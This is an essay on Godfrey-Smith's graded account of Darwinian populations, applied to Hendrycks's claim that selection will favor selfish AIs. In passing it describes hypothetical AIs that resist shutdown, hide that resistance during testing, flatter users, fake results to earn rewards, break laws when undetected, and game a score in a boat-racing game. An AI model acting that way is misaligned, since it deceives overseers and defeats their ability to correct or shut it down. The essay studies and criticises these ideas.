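# Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian populations and whether AI systems evolve

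## What makes a population Darwinian

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ, the differences affect how much they reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed the idea in 1858 to explain how new species arise and how organisms come to look designed for the way they live. The definition does not refer to genes or even living things, so people have also tried applying it to the cells inside a body, songs and customs, and recently artificial intelligence systems. Whether it applies in these cases depends on what a population must be like for natural selection to work in it. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) argues that populations can be more or less Darwinian, in different respects, and that these differences affect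 what evolution can produce in them.

### The Lewontin conditions

Most discussions start from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970 and later reworded. In the version reprinted in 1985, members of a species vary in their traits, the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. These Lewontin conditions are variation, heredity and differences in fitness, where fitness means how much a variant contributes to the next generation.

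The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's own examples, which fits the conditions for a Darwinian population. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and raise more pups, and their pups tend to have long legs too. After enough generations, most of the wolves are long-legged. Many rounds of this process, acting on many traits, could in principle turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

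Lewontin's 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable. But suppose height is heritable and tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, while in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. The population got taller even though fitness was not inherited. The later wording covers this case because it requires the trait, rather than fitness, to be heritable.

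*Evolution at the Origins of Life?* points out that people who apply evolutionary theory outside biology usually use some version of this short recipe and leave out the rest of the theory. Any flaw in the recipe therefore carries over into their work.

### Where the recipe fails

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) collects counterexamples to the recipe, including some in which evolution happens although a condition fails and others in which every condition holds but no evolution occurs.

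Take two types of cell, A and B, which reproduce by splitting in two and always breed true. A cells split after one day, B cells after two. Every cell leaves exactly two offspring, so if fitness is the number of offspring there are no differences in fitness. Yet after two days one A cell has become four and one B cell has become two, and A's share goes on growing. Biologists handle this with age-structured models, which give each type a growth factor per unit of time, λ, by solving

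1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x)

where the sum runs over ages x, l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A the answer is 2 per day, for B it is √2, or about 1.41.

Rewriting the recipe in terms of growth rates would not settle the matter, because the growth-rate formula also relies on assumptions, including asexual reproduction and a stable mix of ages. When each offspring has two parents, a type no longer grows only through its own births. Godfrey-Smith argues that Lewontin's later recipe is an idealization. It is literally true of a simpler population, such as basil plants, in which everyone reproduces in step and generations do not overlap, unlike in humans.

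Culling is also difficult to classify. Suppose a disease kills more individuals of type B than of type A, and none reproduce in the meantime. The mix of types changes because of a difference between them, but heredity plays no role. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to call this a part of natural selection rather than a case of it, but he declines to specify the shortest stretch of the process that would count as a case. He thinks the term "natural selection" applies less and less well as one moves away from the clear cases.

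The cases about heredity are more damaging because the population meets every condition on the list and still does not change. The philosopher Robert Brandon imagined a population in which wealth varies and runs in families, and the rich have more children, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. In a version with twelve individuals, heritability is 0.74 (where 1 means that differences between parents reappear in full between their offspring), and the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last.

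In another example, a population has three short individuals (height 1) and three tall ones (height 2). Five of them have one offspring each, of the same height as the parent. The sixth, a tall one, has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Tall parents have more offspring on average, and taller offspring on average, but mean height remains 1.5 because the parent with the most offspring had three short ones. The distribution of heights can also stay the same when individuals of middling height reproduce most. Selection moves the population towards the middle, but the offspring of middling parents vary towards both extremes, which restores the old distribution each generation.

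### The Price equation

A formula due to George Price makes it easier to see what is going on in these cases:

Δ(mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait, such as height, and the left-hand side is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An individual's w is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own value, and E_w(Δz) is the mean of those differences, with each parent counted in proportion to its fitness. The change in the average is therefore the sum of a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation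 in a few lines by weighting each type by its fitness to get the mix after selection, then letting offspring differ from their parents. If they differ in a consistent direction, the result is a transmission bias, which can add to the effect of selection or cancel it.

A constructed example shows how losing a trait in inheritance can cancel its reproductive advantage. In a population of 100, half have the trait (z = 1) and half lack it (z = 0). Carriers have three offspring each and the others have one, so carriers produce 150 offspring and non-carriers produce 50. If all offspring match their parents, the trait's share rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If a third of the carriers' offspring lose the trait instead, 100 of the 200 offspring have it, and the share stays at 0.50.

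In the equation, mean fitness is 2, so w is 1.5 for carriers and 0.5 for the rest, and Cov(w, z) is +0.25. Carriers produce three quarters of the offspring, and a third of carriers' offspring lack the trait, so the transmission term is 0.75 × (−1/3) = −0.25. The two terms sum to zero, so the trait's share does not change. Yet the population varies, carriers have three times as many offspring, and the trait is heritable, since two thirds of carriers' offspring have it and none of the non-carriers' offspring do. If two thirds of carriers' offspring lost the trait instead, its share would fall to 0.25, then to about 0.17, and eventually towards zero, despite the threefold advantage.

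The philosopher Samir Okasha would say that the population that stays at 0.50 is undergoing natural selection. In his view, the covariance that matters is between a parent's fitness and the average trait of its *offspring*. Lewontin's conditions are meant to link these in two steps, from fitness to the parent's trait and from the parent's trait to the offspring's, but two positive covariances do not guarantee a third. Suppose that all seven offspring of the prolific tall parent above were short. Fitness would still covary positively with the parents' height, and the parents' height with the average height of their offspring, but fitness would covary negatively with the average height of the offspring. Okasha therefore prefers a version of the equation with a different split between selection and inheritance. For the constructed example, it gives +0.17 for selection and −0.17 for bias, where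 the usual version gives +0.25 and −0.25. The calculated effect of selection thus depends partly on which version is used, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle to prefer either, since each mixes fitness and inheritance in one of its terms.

Neither version can distinguish selection from luck, because the covariance is positive even if individuals with more of a trait have more offspring by accident. So Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper also requires that differences in the trait partly cause the differences in reproduction. Its revised summary describes evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. A separate recipe for predicting change assumes discrete generations and rules out directional bias in inheritance. Godfrey-Smith deliberately leaves out two restrictions. He does not require variation to be random, and he does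 not separate natural from artificial selection, because preference and choice play a causal role in many cases that biologists call natural.

### The 2009 framework

The book keeps the three ingredients as a *minimal* concept of a Darwinian population and then sorts populations by how they meet it. *Paradigm* cases meet the conditions in the rich way that lets evolution build new and complex adaptations, while *marginal* cases only approximate the conditions. Godfrey-Smith places populations using a set of parameters, which can be pictured as axes of a space with scores from 0 to 1. *Peter Godfrey-Smith*, O'Connor's (2012) review of the book, lists five parameters and quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that the list is "obviously incomplete". The same five appear in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of three reviews that shares the book's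 title and includes Godfrey-Smith's replies.

**Fidelity of heredity (H)** is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Organisms that inherit through DNA score high, since cells copy it very reliably. The earliest self-copying molecules presumably scored low and risked error catastrophe, in which copying mistakes destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them. High H does not require exact copies. Height can evolve even if no two individuals are the same height, as long as offspring are more like their parents than like others. Perfect copying would not be ideal, because it would produce nothing new.

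**Abundance of variation (V)** is how much the members of a population differ. Apple trees grown from seed differ a good deal, but Red Delicious trees all come from one tree in Iowa through cuttings and grafts, so there is very little variation among them for selection to act on.

**Reproductive competition (α)** is how much one member's success reduces the prospects of the others. Possums on Black Mountain in Canberra compete with one another for food and space, but hardly at all with those on nearby Mount Ainslie, because part of the city lies between them. α is therefore high within each hill but low across the two, which makes it unclear whether the possums form one population or two. Where α is high, an unusually fit newcomer displaces others throughout the population.

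**Continuity (C)** is the degree to which small changes in a trait cause only small changes in fitness. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's model of eye evolution assumes high continuity, with each slight gain in sharpness slightly increasing fitness. Continuity is low if, for example, two genes are harmless singly but lethal together. An organism with one of them would die if a mutation gave it the other, so even if the two plus some third gene would give very high fitness, evolution could not reach that combination by small steps.

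**Dependence on intrinsic character (S)** is the degree to which differences in reproduction are due to individuals' own features rather than to luck or location. S is high when limb length determines which animals escape predators, and low when lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has a large family. Location can be heritable, since many young animals settle near where they were born, but a population whose members differ only in location can evolve little beyond shifting towards the better places.

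S is easy to confuse with another parameter in the book, reproductive specialization (G), which describes how far a collective leaves reproduction to some of its parts. G is high in a bee colony with a queen and in an animal body, where only the germ line (the cells that lead to eggs and sperm) contributes to the next generation. G concerns the organization of a whole, while S concerns the causes of success among the members of a population, and Burian (2010), in another review called *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, keeps them on separate axes. They are still connected, because in a body with high G, whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends largely on whether it happened to end up in the germ line. That is a matter of location, so the body's cells, considered as a population, score low on S. As bodies evolved, the cells in them became less Darwinian than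 their free-living ancestors, a change Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing.

### Why high scores matter

The bare conditions are enough for a trait to become more common. Evolving an eye takes more, because it requires a long series of improvements, each built on the last. Every step needs some variation to start from, each improvement has to survive copying until the next one arrives, and there has to be a path along which each small change helps the animal reproduce. Reproductive success must also depend on the quality of the eye rather than on luck. One low score can stop the series even if the others are high, which is why the paradigm cases sit together in one corner of the space.

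Populations elsewhere in the space go wrong in different ways. When H is low, improvements are lost. When C is low, the population gets stuck on a mediocre design because every neighboring design is worse. As S falls, the population's makeup increasingly changes at random, which is called drift. Godfrey-Smith therefore treats selection and drift as regions of the same space, with populations in between, whereas biologists often treat them as rival forces. Burian finds this account of drift especially useful.

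### Objections

O'Connor mainly doubts that a single score can capture a property such as continuity (C). Continuity might be moderate everywhere in one population, while in another, half of the possible changes make no difference to fitness and the other half make large, erratic differences. The two may have the same average C but would evolve quite differently. Scoring them only as high or low wouldn't help, since it is unclear which should get which score. Godfrey-Smith calls the space a "heuristic device" and is willing to retreat to coarse scores. That is a fair answer if the aim is to notice what matters in a population, but a poor one for comparing two populations that both fall somewhere in the middle. O'Connor notes that adding more axes would take away the simplicity that made the picture useful.

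Sterelny regards α as a placeholder for something more complicated. In a large forest, each tree competes with its neighbors and they with theirs, while trees a kilometer apart hardly affect each other. He points out that such a chain is neither one population nor many. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is central, but argues that an element is missing and uses the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability to supply it. Roughly, individuals are exchangeable when one could take over another's place in the population's way of life. Some such addition seems necessary, because a heron and a crab that hunt the same small fish reduce each other's prospects, yet nobody would call them members of one evolving population.

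Sterelny's deeper disagreement is about S. A beaver behind a deep, well-sited dam is safer than one behind a poor dam, and dam-building surely evolved because such differences mattered, even though living behind a good dam is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver. Sterelny would separate relations that an animal makes and maintains from those that merely happen to it, like being near the lightning. Godfrey-Smith could reply that the disposition to build is intrinsic even if the dam is not. He makes the same point about a rat's food preferences, which are features of the rat even though they depend on what its mother ate. This reply preserves S, but the score then depends on whether one describes the trait as the building or as the dam.

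Godfrey-Smith extended the framework to handle a related case, the partnership between bullhorn acacias and ants. The trees grow hollow structures in which the ants live, and the ants guard the trees. The partnership does not reproduce as a unit, because acacias produce acacias, ants produce ants, and a young tree gets its ants from wherever they happen to come. A collection of tree-and-ant pairs is therefore at best a marginal Darwinian population, even though each pair is intricately designed. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two ways of explaining where such things came from. In a *direct* explanation, selection among things of a certain kind produced new things of that kind. In a *co-evolutionary* one, two or more populations evolved, each as part of the other's environment, and the combination resulted. This distinction seems right, and it limits what one may infer from a low score. If a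 collection of things is marginal, selection *among those things* probably did not build their complexity, but they may still be complex.

The biologist Queller objects that genes do well on all five parameters, although Godfrey-Smith regards most genes as marginal at best. Genes vary, organisms copy them very faithfully, alternative versions compete for the same place in the genome, and their effects influence how they spread. Godfrey-Smith's reasons concern whether genes are countable individuals and whether they reproduce by their own means. Scoring a population on the five parameters therefore requires first deciding what its members are and what counts as one of them reproducing, which the book handles with separate parameters.

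### A scale or a definition

Dennett welcomes the graded approach as Darwinism about Darwinism. Biologists can study the animals between reptiles and mammals without drawing a sharp boundary, and the same is true of natural selection. They can describe a disputed case without having to classify it as Darwinian or not. A population might have faithful heredity but little competition, or plenty of variation but success that is mostly luck, and biologists can form some expectation of what will happen from either description.

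If the conditions in a strict definition were sufficient, anyone who checked that a population met them could deduce that it will change. The 2007 cases show that Lewontin's conditions never quite supported this deduction, and the repaired recipe supports it only for simplified populations. The scale doesn't support such a deduction, but we have more reason to expect complex adaptations the nearer a population lies to the paradigm corner. There is also no rule for weighing one parameter against another, so two people may agree on every score and still disagree about how Darwinian the population is overall. Almost anything that persists and varies can be placed somewhere in the space, so calling a population Darwinian tells us little unless we also say where it lies.

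## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favor selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that the AIs which spread most will therefore tend to be bad for people. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and wrote the paper for a wide audience. People were still arguing about it in May 2026, when Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) called it "seminal". In steps, the argument goes like this:

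1. AI agents vary.
2. Later versions retain features of earlier ones.
3. Different variants propagate at different rates.
4. Competition between companies and between countries makes this selection a dominant force in AI development.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
6. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

The conclusion is about *influential* AIs. Hendrycks allows that some developers may build altruistic ones, but expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

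### The support for each step

**Variation.** Hendrycks expects many AIs rather than one, because AIs have so far improved gradually and because different users want different things. Companies will want agents that make money, armies will want something else, and individuals will tune a general model to their own needs. He also lists benefits of variety. For example, a single disease is less likely to destroy a field sown with several kinds of seed, and a group of models usually predicts better than any one of them. The condition doesn't depend on these benefits, since it only requires that AIs differ, which they obviously do.

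Hendrycks calls heredity "retention." Developers copy code, adapt old versions, and build new AIs that imitate earlier ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

**Differences in fitness.** For Hendrycks, an AI's fitness is the degree to which it propagates. Useful AIs sell, suppliers keep improving what sells, and competitors imitate it. But an AI might also spread by seeming more useful than it is. People reward a model for answers they believe to be true, so training can favor telling them what they want to hear. People are also more likely to switch off an AI when doing so is easy than when it is deeply embedded in a company's daily operations. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, adds the example of recommendation algorithms. Social media platforms keep and refine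 the algorithms that hook users and drop the rest, so addictive algorithms spread. This example supports his argument well because people choose the algorithms at every step and, on his account, the result still does massive harm.

So far the argument establishes little, because almost anything that people copy with variations meets the conditions. Hendrycks's own appendix applies them to legal systems, musical genres and car designs. The important question is how strong selection is compared with everything developers do on purpose, and Hendrycks largely accepts this. He thinks that once the conditions hold, the only open question is how intense selection will be, and he expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, there are many different ones, and competition is fierce.

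Hendrycks supports this partly with scenarios. In one, a chief executive lets an AI draft emails, then run the inbox, then spend money, and relaxes supervision each time because rivals who supervise less are pulling ahead. In another, a government at war accepts a 10% chance of losing control of its AI weapons because it is certain to lose the war without them. He also cites historical examples. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then turned to deep learning systems, which learn from examples or by playing against themselves. These systems perform better but are much harder to understand. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, despite its developers' efforts to prevent this.

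This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not that AIs which resist control outcompete AIs which accept it. Deep learning displaced programs like Deep Blue because it was more versatile, and its opacity was a side effect.

Hendrycks supports the general claim that natural selection favors selfishness mostly with examples from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made male lions kind to all cubs would not last long. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young.

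Hendrycks offers a more specific mechanism for AIs. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that helps and nobody will notice. It will tend to get better results, so people will tend to copy it. This seems right if detection is poor. But if people sometimes catch the second AI breaking the law and stop using it, it may lose more copies than it gains. How often they would catch it is an empirical question, which the examples of lions and cuckoos don't help to answer.

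Hendrycks hedges the conclusion in the paper, writing that selection "may be" dominant and that altruistic AIs might turn out to be the fittest, though he thinks this unlikely by default. In his lecture slides from the following year, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), he states more firmly that advanced AIs "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate" which AIs become influential, though his outline of the argument on the next slide still uses "may".

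### Why altruism would not extend to humans

Animals sometimes help one another even when it reduces their own chances of surviving or reproducing. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and worker ants serve a colony without having young of their own. Evolution might likewise produce AIs that are kind to people, but Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations of altruism and argues that none of them would make AIs altruistic toward humans.

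In reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects a return, either directly or through a better reputation. This requires the other party to have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and an AI far more capable than any human would have as little reason to cooperate with us. It might well reciprocate with other AIs, however.

Kin selection favors helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard condition, r × b > c, where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks words the inequality backwards, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Humans and AIs share so little of the relevant information that r is close to zero, whereas two copies of the same AI would be about as closely related as possible. Kin selection would therefore make AIs favor one another.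 Group selection has a similar drawback, because a group of AIs gains from including humans only if the humans contribute something, and competition between groups tends to make their members vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to other troops.

Finally, a very intelligent AI might work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks replies that this would protect us only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He doubts that we should bet on all of this. A powerful utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might conclude that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie to us but take no interest in whether our lives go well. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that human utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to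 fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. That danger comes from what people want, so it would exist even if AIs did not evolve.

Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity is strongest for a future in which AIs no longer need people. He concedes that reciprocity makes sense while humans can still benefit AIs, and people have a great deal to offer AIs as long as people decide which ones to run and copy.

Hendrycks admits that all his countermeasures have weaknesses, so he wants to combine them. Some concern the AIs themselves, such as better training objectives, an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Others are political, including regulation, a coalition of AIs that restrains defectors, denying AIs rights for several decades, and international cooperation to reduce the pressure to compete.

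### What Hendrycks takes from Godfrey-Smith

Hendrycks doesn't cite the 2009 book or use its distinction between paradigm and marginal cases. He treats the intensity of selection as a matter of degree, and two of the factors he thinks it depends on, variety and competition, roughly match Godfrey-Smith's V and α. But he doesn't list fidelity, continuity or dependence on intrinsic character. He cites a 2000 paper by Godfrey-Smith for the claim that retention does not require reproduction, and in the appendix he draws twice on the 2007 paper, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*.

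Hendrycks first uses Godfrey-Smith's work to state the conditions for natural selection more strictly. Like Godfrey-Smith's recipe for predicting change, the stricter version requires a causal link between trait and reproduction and rules out biased inheritance. But Hendrycks replaces "number of offspring" with "quantity of information", and "directional bias" with "developmental bias".

Both changes cause problems. Offspring can be counted, at least in clear cases, but it is hard to know how much information an AI leaves behind. A model whose outputs end up in a thousand training sets might leave more or less information than a model with ten exact copies. Godfrey-Smith would probably dislike the phrase anyway. In his reply to Dennett, printed with the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, he denies that inheritance is essentially a transfer of information. He thinks what matters is that structure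 in the parent leads to similar structure in the offspring. Biologists normally use "developmental bias" for the tendency of development to produce some variants more readily than others. Hendrycks presumably means a consistent difference between parents and offspring, since that is the condition he is borrowing.

Hendrycks also quotes Godfrey-Smith to explain why he does not separate artificial from natural selection. According to Hendrycks, Godfrey-Smith holds that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". The quoted words are accurate, but Godfrey-Smith applied them to "a dichotomy between natural and artificial selection", to explain why his summary leaves that distinction out. This looks like a slip, because the surrounding sentences in Hendrycks's appendix are about the distinction. The remark supports his claim that a population under human control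 can meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, but he also needs a reason to expect breeders and wild environments to favor the same traits, which it does not provide.

### Retention with a bias

In the main text, Hendrycks's requirement for retention is very weak, since new AIs need only come about by "being influenced by earlier generations in any way". The appendix, however, requires retention without bias. AI development easily meets the first requirement but may well fail the second, because developers deliberately change each new model in particular directions.

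The earlier example of a trait with a threefold reproductive advantage shows how much this matters. Neither Hendrycks nor Godfrey-Smith applies it to AI, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose half of all AI agents tend to resist shutdown, and developers derive three times as many new agents from each of these as from each of the others. As before, the tendency holds steady if developers train it out of a third of the resisters' descendants, and dies out if they train it out of two thirds.

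More generally, let k be the advantage and m the fraction of the resisters' descendants that lose the tendency. A share of p in one generation becomes

p′ = k(1 − m)p / (kp + 1 − p)

in the next. The share eventually settles at 1 − km/(k − 1), or at zero if m is at least 1 − 1/k. With a threefold advantage, removing the tendency from only 10% of descendants would leave it in 85% of agents. With a tenfold advantage, developers would have to remove it from 90% of descendants to get rid of it.

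AIs can vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at very different rates while the selfish trait disappears, so the loose version of the retention premise doesn't support the conclusion that natural selection will favor selfish AIs.

Hendrycks could reply that training may hide an agent's resistance to shutdown without removing it. He points out that Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road, and he expects capable AIs to behave well in testing for a similar reason. An agent that has learned to hide its resistance still has it, so m should count only agents that have actually lost it. The calculation also assumes that training affects all resisters alike. If a single developer never trains the tendency out, and its agents keep the full advantage, their descendants will come to dominate however careful other developers are. Whether the trait spreads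 therefore depends on how well the training works and how widely developers use it, and neither can be worked out from Lewontin's conditions.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for egoistic or nepotistic behavior that increases propagation, "often at the expense of others", whether or not the agent intends anything. In the appendix he often adopts an information-centered view, on which a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish, even though she is an altruist as an individual, because her death helps relatives who share her genetic information. An AI that helps other AIs but not humans is likewise selfish, and so is one that puts people out of work without knowing what a human is. A selfish agent in this sense need not seek power or even preserve itself, since doing either can reduce fitness.

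Under this definition, the claim that selection favors selfishness is close to trivial, because whatever spreads by selection has effects that help it spread. An honest, obedient AI that people copy because they like it would arguably count as selfish. But Hendrycks's conclusion that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans" doesn't follow from this broad definition, because it uses "selfish" in a sense much closer to the ordinary one.

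The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, illustrate the difference with cocker spaniels. One could say that spaniel genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and fluffy fur. They consider this misleading rather than strictly false. It adds nothing to the explanation that breeders like cute dogs, and it doesn't show that spaniels want to dominate their owners. They suggest a narrower use of "selfish" for AIs that understand their own situation. Such an AI is selfish to the extent that its continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. Many AIs could spread without being selfish in this sense.

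Godfrey-Smith has broader doubts about treating evolution as a contest between agents with agendas, a habit he calls an "uneasy mix of the metaphorical and the literal". In his reply to Dennett, he describes a case from Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli in which this habit misleads. Some organisms carry a gene A and others a gene B. Each gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps neighbors, but producing it lowers the carrier's own fitness. The two genes together are lethal, so no living organism has both. If A carriers interact with B carriers, and organisms with neither gene interact with their own kind, both genes spread. This happens even though help from A carriers never reaches another A carrier. Someone looking for a selfish gene that helps copies of itself would find none and wrongly expect the altruism to die out.

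Hendrycks argues from kinship that preserving humans would not help AIs propagate, because we are too different from them. But difference alone does not prevent mutual help from spreading. Mutual help fails to spread when one side has nothing to give back. Hendrycks already makes that point in his argument about reciprocity, so the argument from kinship adds less than it seems to.

Dennett defends talk of agents in biology and objects that Godfrey-Smith's book gives no examples of biologists misled by such talk. He may be right about biology, where everyone knows that genes do not plan. The risk of confusion is greater with AIs, which might really have goals, so a reader can easily mistake a claim about which AIs spread for a claim about what they want. Hendrycks could avoid the problem by dropping the word "selfish" and arguing directly that deceptive or hard-to-remove AIs will spread. He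 does argue this in places, but that argument needs evidence about those particular traits, and the example of lions supports it much less.

### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen discussed Hendrycks's argument in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He asked why Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen also reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how well tested a model should be before someone in Hendrycks's position announces such a figure.

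Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He suspected that most of us do not look for ruthlessness in an assistant. He also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, which reward someone according to results when nobody can fully supervise the work. Such contracts might get the best possible result from AIs that are indifferent to risk, while AIs that dislike risk will shirk somewhat. If AIs shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

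People will almost certainly favor AIs that please them, but this supports Hendrycks's argument as well as Cowen's. Flattery also pleases people, so a model of this selection would have to distinguish how good an AI seems to its users from how good it is for them. The contracts seem less reliable, because they require AIs to care about the reward and people to measure the results correctly, and an AI that can fake its results can collect the reward without earning it.

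Cowen also thought the evidence on incentives was thin. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and began pushing children in, and of people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty, a story Cowen thinks is probably false. Hendrycks has a better example, an AI in a boat-racing game that circled to hit the same three targets repeatedly and never finished the course. It shows an AI exploiting a badly designed score, but it is little evidence of which AIs would spread through a market. A model of that spread would need at least the two quantities from the shutdown example, the advantage a trait brings and the rate at which training removes it. Hendrycks estimates neither, though Harris's 2026 paper on self-designing AIs has since offered a formal theory of how AIs might evolve.

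## What reproduces in AI, and how Darwinian the result is

Measuring a trait's reproductive advantage among AIs requires deciding what counts as an AI and what counts as its offspring. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model, then retires it and trains a replacement using its design and some of its data. One could say the model had a million offspring, one, or none. Botanists face a similar question with aspens, which send up new trunks from shared roots. A new trunk could count as a new tree or as part of the old one.

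### Reproducing with and without help

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book sorts reproducers into three families. *Simple* reproducers, such as bacteria, make new individuals with their own machinery and have no parts that can do the same. *Collective* reproducers have parts that also reproduce. A dog is one because its cells divide, and a herd of buffalo may be another. *Scaffolded* reproducers depend on something else to copy them, as a virus depends on the cell it infects.

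With collectives, it can be hard to tell reproduction from growth. When a buffalo herd splits in two, it may have had offspring, or there may simply be more buffalo than before. Godfrey-Smith uses three measures to address this. *Bottleneck* (B) is the degree to which each new collective starts small. A dog starts as one cell, so a mutation in that cell ends up throughout the body and can change how the whole animal works, whereas a herd that splits starts as half a herd. *Reproductive specialization* (G) is high in bee colonies with a queen. *Integration* (I) is the degree to which the parts divide labor and depend on one another. Dogs score high on all three measures and herds score low. Oaks fall in between because they grow from a single cell but can form acorns on many branches.

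Hendrycks avoids these questions by requiring only that earlier AIs influence later ones, with or without reproduction. Change can accumulate that way, but without parents and offspring, we can't measure fitness by counting offspring or fidelity by comparing them with their parents. Boudry and Friederich list empires among the marginal cases because empires grow at different rates but have no clear births. Hendrycks's loose condition therefore puts AI in Godfrey-Smith's space, but perhaps only at the marginal end.

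AIs that have parents are mostly scaffolded reproducers, because engineers and servers copy them. That alone is no reason to rank them as weakly Darwinian, since flu viruses can't copy themselves either and they evolve very effectively.

### What machine learning selects

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that machine learning and nature select for different things. Nature selects animals that survive to reproduce, so an animal's features are there because they helped its ancestors do so or came along with features that did. AI developers instead keep parameters (the numbers a model learns) that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures and datasets that reliably produce useful systems. None of this rewards a system for continuing to exist. An application may also combine dozens of models that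 start up for one task and then stop, so it is unclear what would survive.

Drexler seems right about parameters, and one could add that training by gradient descent hardly involves a population, since it repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers. Even a bad intermediate state helps determine the next adjustment, whereas a failed organism, as Drexler notes, contributes nothing. Architectures are more Darwinian, because researchers try many of them, copy the ones that work and modify the copies. But selection among architectures would mainly explain why they are good at learning, and it gives little reason to expect a running model to protect itself.

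Drexler's argument is weaker where he observes that nobody makes a system's persistence a training objective, because selection favors survival in wolves without anyone making it an objective. Hendrycks's claim is about which systems people keep and copy, and Drexler accepts that companies deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes. That is selection among whole systems. In a footnote he also warns about "economic optimisation pressures on AI/corporate entities". So Drexler shows that much of the selection in AI acts on something other than whole systems, but some still acts on them.

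### Five populations on the scale

Boudry and Friederich discuss AI development as a whole and do not score particular populations. The ratings below are rough judgments based on how five populations work. Two of the five come from experiments. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs copy themselves.

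| Population | Fidelity (H) | Variation (V) | Competition (α) | Continuity (C) | Intrinsic character (S) | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies of one model | Almost perfect | Almost none | Low | No variants to compare | Very low | Marginal |
| Successive models from one laboratory | Medium | Low | High, but among very few | Uncertain | Medium | Marginal |
| Models derived from open weights | High for weights, lower for listed traits | High | Medium | Uncertain | Medium | Minimal |
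| Darwin Gödel Machine agents | High | Low to medium | Low | Medium | High | Minimal |
| Tierra programs | High | High | High | Medium | Fairly high | Nearest to paradigm |

Running copies of one model are like Red Delicious apple trees. Copying is nearly perfect, so there is almost no variation for selection to act on, and which copy gets more work depends on traffic and free servers. The copies resemble the cells of a body more than a population of organisms. Each starts from the same file of weights, which acts as a germ line because what a copy learns in a conversation normally isn't passed on. Even when many copies pool their experience into shared updates, which Drexler calls fleet learning, the updates preserve knowledge without preserving any individual copy. The copies would have to be rated as more Darwinian if agents kept their own notes and passed them on to new copies, because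 the copies would then differ in something heritable.

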